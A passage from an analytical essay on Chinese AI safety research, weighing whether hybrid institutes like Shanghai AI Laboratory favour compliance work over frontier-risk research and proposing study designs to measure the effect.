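The compliance market sells products like guardrails, which here also reduced severe risks. Some of an institute's research on helping companies pass the filing could therefore protect people from harms much worse than forbidden opinions. But guardrails work only when people use the model through a service that has them, not when they download DeepSeek's weights.

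No public record connects DeepSeek's improvement to research at a hybrid institute. Good evidence would include a technical report that named an institute's training data or defence method, or a developer's explanation of why it changed a safeguard. The amount of research done in a country is also a poor guide to the safety of its models. The Cognitive Revolution's host argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead in safeguards, and that other American companies look much more like the Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on their own safety teams.

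### What else could explain the differences

Even if a proper count showed that hybrid institutes spend a smaller share of their time on severe risks than universities do, the hybrid form would be only one of several possible causes.

National regulation is the most obvious alternative explanation for an institute's balance between compliance and frontier risk work. Comparing Shanghai AI Laboratory with Stanford University mixes the effect of the laboratory's hybrid form with the effect of China's filing system, so the comparison has to be between institutions in the same country. Even then, the two effects are hard to separate, because the laboratory's director also leads work on the national standards.

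Talent is harder to account for. In 2024, eight of the 11 groups on Concordia AI's list had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, ranked among the most cited 2 percent of scientists in the field, or both. Such researchers can choose their subjects and employers. If those who worry about loss of control prefer universities, universities will produce more research on it regardless of the funding rules.

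Laboratories that train strong models also have better access to them than outsiders do. They can examine a model before release and study its internal workings, while outsiders often have to send questions to a finished service, as Concordia AI did with DeepSeek's. Open weights narrow the gap, but experiments on a very large model still take more computing power than most departments have.

Some of the growth since 2023 may also reflect research fashion and have little to do with any Chinese sponsor. The Cognitive Revolution's host found that many Chinese safety papers closely resemble earlier or parallel Western work on self-replication, deception and models that recognise when they are being tested. Caixin reports that researchers in mainland China concentrate more heavily on popular subjects than researchers elsewhere.

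A better comparison would follow the same people as they change employers, which holds talent roughly constant. Suppose researchers spend 40 percent of their time on frontier risks at universities and 35 percent after moving to hybrid institutes, while similar colleagues who stay at universities go from 40 to 50 percent over the same years. The movers' share fell by 5 points but would probably have risen by 10 if they had stayed, so the estimated effect of moving is a drop of 15 points. National rules and research trends affect both groups and largely cancel out. The study would also match people with similar access to models and computing power, or at least report how much that access changed with the move. The people classifying the work should not know where its authors were employed, and they would need internal project records as well as papers.

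People choose to move, however, and some go to an institute because they are tired of theory. A change that staff did not choose would provide more convincing evidence. For example, one city might start to let firms spend innovation vouchers on safety testing while a similar city did not. If institutes in the first city then shifted staff from frontier research to testing, and those in the second did not, the voucher rule would be the likely cause. This comparison would measure the effect of a funding rule, not of the hybrid form as a whole, but it would still be useful because sponsors can change such a rule.

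The main obstacle to measuring this balance is the small number of institutes. Only eight of Concordia AI's 28 leading groups are outside universities, and some of those are company teams. Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about 50 of the papers each year, enough to estimate the share of its papers on frontier risk to within about 13 percentage points either way. Another thousand papers from the laboratory would make that estimate much more precise, but they would not show how institutes with other directors and government backers divide their work.
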